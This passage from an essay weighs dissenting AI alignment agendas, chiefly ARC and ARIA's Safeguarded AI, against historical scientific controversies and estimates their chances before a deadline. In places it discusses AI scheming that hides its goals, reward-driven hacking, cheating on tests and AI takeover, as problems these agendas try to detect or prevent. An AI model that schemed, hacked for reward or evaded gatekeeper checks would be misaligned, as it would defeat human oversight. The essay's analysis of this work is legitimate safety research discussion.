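The former ARC researcher David Matolcsi examined the difficulties in a series of posts. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic asked how ARC's method would reliably explain scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals, when scheming adds nothing to the model's measured performance. The method would have to spend effort on scheming but not on countless other features that don't affect measured performance. In a 2026 reply, ARC claimed to have clearer and bolder answers than a year earlier, but admitted that they might not reassure the critic.

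ARC's director gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The director also thinks that if its research agenda fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is providing £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's founder, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under such guarantees. He hoped that success would build agreement to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

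A guarantee needs a mathematical model of the system, a definition of safe, and a certificate that the system meets that definition. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation *x* from its target every second. The quantity x² then falls to a quarter of its value every second. Anyone who checks this knows that the deviation will shrink towards zero from any starting point, without simulating them all. For a grid run by a neural network, a quantity that keeps falling like this is very hard to find but much easier to check. The research programme therefore uses AI to search for the quantity and a small, trusted program to check it.

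However, the guarantee applies to the real grid only as far as the model of the grid is accurate. People would have to check the model and the definition of safety very carefully.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have trained AI systems to use these tools. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to think the agency would probably not select a team, because he expected ordinary AI development to supply most of the abilities soon. When a colleague asked "What if we just stop it right now?", he quickly agreed.

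Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that ARIA had moved the £18 million for that phase into its mathematical toolkit. She added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA says faster progress falsified a founding hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It also cancelled a further round of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme ends in 2027.

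ARIA openly abandoned an assumption when events contradicted it, which Lenat seldom did with Cyc. But ARIA's aim has also narrowed. A firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness, one of Dalrymple's proposed demonstrations, would be useful and would support the toolkit, but it would not show that a gatekeeper can make powerful AI safe.

### Arguments from history

Yudkowsky has made two general arguments about when to side with a minority. In the 2009 essay *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, he proposed choosing a few questions on which the majority is clearly wrong, finding people who answer them correctly and giving more weight to their other unusual opinions. This works only if the judge already knows the right answers, and physicists still dispute one of Yudkowsky's test questions, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Carey would also have passed a test on continental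 drift, but anyone who then gave more weight to his other views would have been misled about an expanding Earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* makes a better argument, based on incentives. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading on it, so easy errors in share prices soon disappear. Errors can last much longer in a field where the people who could correct them wouldn't gain by it. AI companies profit from methods that improve their products within months, so their neglect of slow theoretical work is weaker evidence against it than if they had considered and rejected it. This can't show that any particular theory is right, though, because companies neglect bad theories for the same reason.

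Scott Alexander regards the history of AI risk as a success for ordinary science. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began writing about it extensively in the early 2000s, and about ten years later many established researchers took it seriously. Alexander claimed only that there was no longer a consensus against Bostrom, not that these researchers agreed with him. In *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* he predicted that textbooks would credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with discovering the problem and dismiss the "weird guys in Berkeley".

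The concern became more respectable in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But Alexander's ten years are how long the worry took to be taken seriously. By then MIRI was giving up most of its research on a solution. Researchers can accept that a dissenter has found a real problem and still reject the proposed remedy, so ten years is a poor guide to how long an alignment agenda will need to gain acceptance.

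*Returning to ARC* also appeals to history. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost all of the thousands of surprising patterns they have met, which gives ARC's director some hope that neural networks can be explained too. This evidence probably has a selection bias of its own, because researchers prefer patterns they expect to explain and write about the ones they have explained. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, selects patterns that reduce error, whether or not anyone can explain them.

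Critics can use Cyc in the same way, because networks that learned from data overtook its hand-written knowledge. The comparison fits Safeguarded AI best, since that programme also needs formal descriptions of the world. But Cyc relied on trained specialists to write each axiom, while ARIA expects AI to write most of the descriptions and proofs. If that works, the labour that held Cyc back may not hold back Safeguarded AI.

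### What would settle them

Geologists on both sides accepted the magnetic stripes as a fair test, and doctors on both sides could count relapses. The table gives possible tests for the alignment agendas. ARC has named its own warning sign, but the researchers may not have agreed to the other tests.

| Agenda | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | A design based on the theory keeps its goals where others lose them | No clear test | Unknown |
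| Natural abstractions | Networks trained on different data share concepts | Their concepts do not translate | Now, for the first step |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A practical algorithm keeps the theory's guarantees | Long search finds no efficient algorithm | Unknown |
| ARC | Its estimates beat sampling on trained networks | Even toy examples keep failing | 2027 |
| Safeguarded AI | Verified systems withstand expert attackers | Attackers get in through false assumptions | 2027 |

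None of these tests involves the systems that worry the dissenters most. ARC could train a small network to misbehave on one input in a billion and then see whether its method finds the fault. If it does, a sceptic could accept the result and still doubt that the method would work on an AI capable of deceiving its makers. Testing that directly would require building such an AI, and a failure might then be impossible to correct.

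ARC's director thinks this gap is smaller than it looks. In *Returning to ARC*, the director writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack into the company Hugging Face to earn reward and one that tries to take over the US government. If so, tests on present systems are good evidence about later ones. But the director's claim is itself a forecast, and a change in what systems can hide could matter even if their motives stay the same.

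An agenda can still fail an early test decisively. If ARC cannot explain a toy network, nobody has reason to trust it with a large one. Early tests are therefore better at eliminating these agendas than at vindicating them. They are also useful to funders. Suppose ARC has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that right programmes pass the first year's tests 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 50 per cent. Passing would raise ARC's chance to about 17 per cent, and failing would lower it to about 2 per cent.

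### Success before a deadline

Wegener's theory was worth as much in 1967 as it would have been in 1930. An alignment method that arrives after the systems it was meant for may be worth very little. If a programme has probability *p* of being right and an average wait of *W* years when it is, its chance of succeeding within *T* years is

p × (1 − e^(−T/W))

This calculation uses the same constant yearly rate as the earlier one about years without success. In the next table, every programme has an assumed 20 per cent chance of being right, which is generous for a minority programme.

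| Average wait if right | Success within 2 years | Within 6 years | Within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.6% | 14% | 20% |
| 25 years | 1.5% | 4.3% | 12% |
| 100 years | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

Two years is slightly longer than OpenAI gave itself in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Six years from now is 2032, the median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll. Twenty-four years is roughly the time until 2050, the median date for AGI among experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute also set a demanding standard for AGI, which had to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

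These three dates are for different events, and none marks exactly when current alignment methods would fail. Still, someone who expects a 25-year wait would think the same agenda eight times as likely to succeed within 24 years as within two. People who disagree about funding theoretical research may agree on its merits and differ only on when powerful AI will arrive.

The table also shows why MIRI could reasonably move from research to policy. Delaying dangerous systems from two years away to six would raise the chance for an agenda with a 25-year wait from 1.5 to 4.3 per cent. Such a delay would also help every other safety programme, but it would be hard to achieve. ARC's director thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

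ARC's estimate is roughly compatible with these figures. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that both of its bets are right. A 10 per cent chance of success before the deadline then implies an average wait of about 7 years if the deadline is two years away, or 21 years if it is six. The shorter wait would be fast compared with the vindicated programmes in the earlier table, where even the bacterial theory of ulcers took 11 years.

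### Could AI shorten the wait?

Past waiting times may overestimate future ones if machines now do much of the research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

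Help of this kind would be most useful to Safeguarded AI, which needs a very large number of checked proofs. ARIA dropped its training phase because it expected other developers' models to become good at this work. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary software test, because the proof must cover every case.

ARC could benefit as well. Many of its problems involve finding an estimate that is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, and researchers can score the answers. The work is also easy to divide among people or machines by kind of network. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of it as possible. But a theorem-proving model would help less with detecting good answers given for bad reasons, because nobody has stated the conjecture it would need to prove.

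Agent foundations would probably gain least from AI assistance, because its main difficulty is finding the right definitions. A computer can check that a theorem about "agents" follows from its assumptions, but not that the definition fits the AI systems people are worried about. Kosoy's agenda has the same difficulty, although AI could prove many of its theorems once she and her colleagues had settled the definitions. Natural abstractions also has an experimental side, and AI could run its comparisons between networks much faster than people can.

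If AI did all the work ten times faster, an average wait of 25 years would fall to 2.5, and the chance of success within two years would rise from 1.5 to 11 per cent. The gain would be much smaller if AI sped up only the proofs and calculations. Suppose these take 15 of the 25 years, and people need the other 10 to decide what to prove and whether to believe the result. The wait would then fall to 11.5 years, and the chance of success within two years would rise to 3.2 per cent.

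AI can also speed up the development of more powerful AI. The formula depends only on the ratio of *T* to *W*, so halving both the wait and the time left would not change the chance of success. Automation therefore helps an alignment agenda only if it speeds up that agenda more than it speeds up development of the systems the agenda is meant to control. Even then, faster research cannot raise the chance above the original 20 per cent.

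Researchers also need to be able to trust their AI assistants. *Returning to ARC* warns that AI systems may keep producing conceptual research that looks good in the short term but is really "slop". Someone would have to read it all, and capable readers would already be scarce. Formal proofs avoid part of this problem, which is another reason to expect automation to favour the more mathematical agendas.

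### Discounting the dissenters, or ignoring the history

A funder could conclude from the historical cases that dissenting alignment agendas deserve little money. Most rejected programmes probably fail, and several of these agendas share weaknesses with Cyc. Few independent groups work on them, and they have no public benchmark on which they could beat a rival. MIRI has largely left its own field, and Safeguarded AI has given up part of its original aim. The best available evidence supports giving each agenda a low chance of success.

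A defender could reply that these cases are too different from alignment to be a guide. Wegener and Weber made claims about nature, whereas alignment researchers are trying to build something. Only neural networks and Cyc are close comparisons, and two cases are too few to give a success rate. The alignment field is also young, and most of its researchers have neglected these agendas rather than tested and refuted them. Unlike past programmes, alignment research also has to succeed before a machine makes its researchers obsolete.

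The defender is right about the rate, since nobody can derive 2 or 10 per cent for ARC from the history of geology. But some of the differences between the historical cases and alignment count against the dissenters. Alignment has a deadline, which makes a long wait worse, and it lacks a decisive test, which makes it easier to persist with a mistake. The historical cases also still help in choosing among the agendas. ARC and Safeguarded AI should both produce results by the end of 2027 that outsiders can judge, and ARC has said what would worry it. Agent foundations offers neither such results nor such a statement, so although it may be correct, it is very hard to know when to stop pursuing it.

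Even a very low success rate for dissenters would not show that the majority's methods work. If the continents had not moved, geologists who believed in fixed continents would have been right, but in alignment the majority and the dissenters can both be wrong. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally do not believe that current research is on track to solve the problem, or that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well.

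ARC's director puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 per cent. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* found this too optimistic, because the post also acknowledges that today's systems are not aligned with human intent. The commenter argued that most so-called alignment techniques are ordinary training with better-chosen rewards, and saw little progress in the rest. The director replied that "break down" meant only that nobody could get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. By that standard the methods have not failed yet, and developers could push them much harder. The director added that an AI takeover could still happen if developers badly apply methods that work in principle.

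These figures also imply a limit on how much a backup can achieve. If existing methods have a 25 per cent chance of breaking down, and ARC has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ARC would be available as a replacement in 2.5 per cent of cases. The director's own example gives a smaller benefit, a fall in takeover risk from 20 to 19.6 per cent. That could be an excellent result for a small group of researchers, but it doesn't justify moving hundreds of people out of mainstream work.
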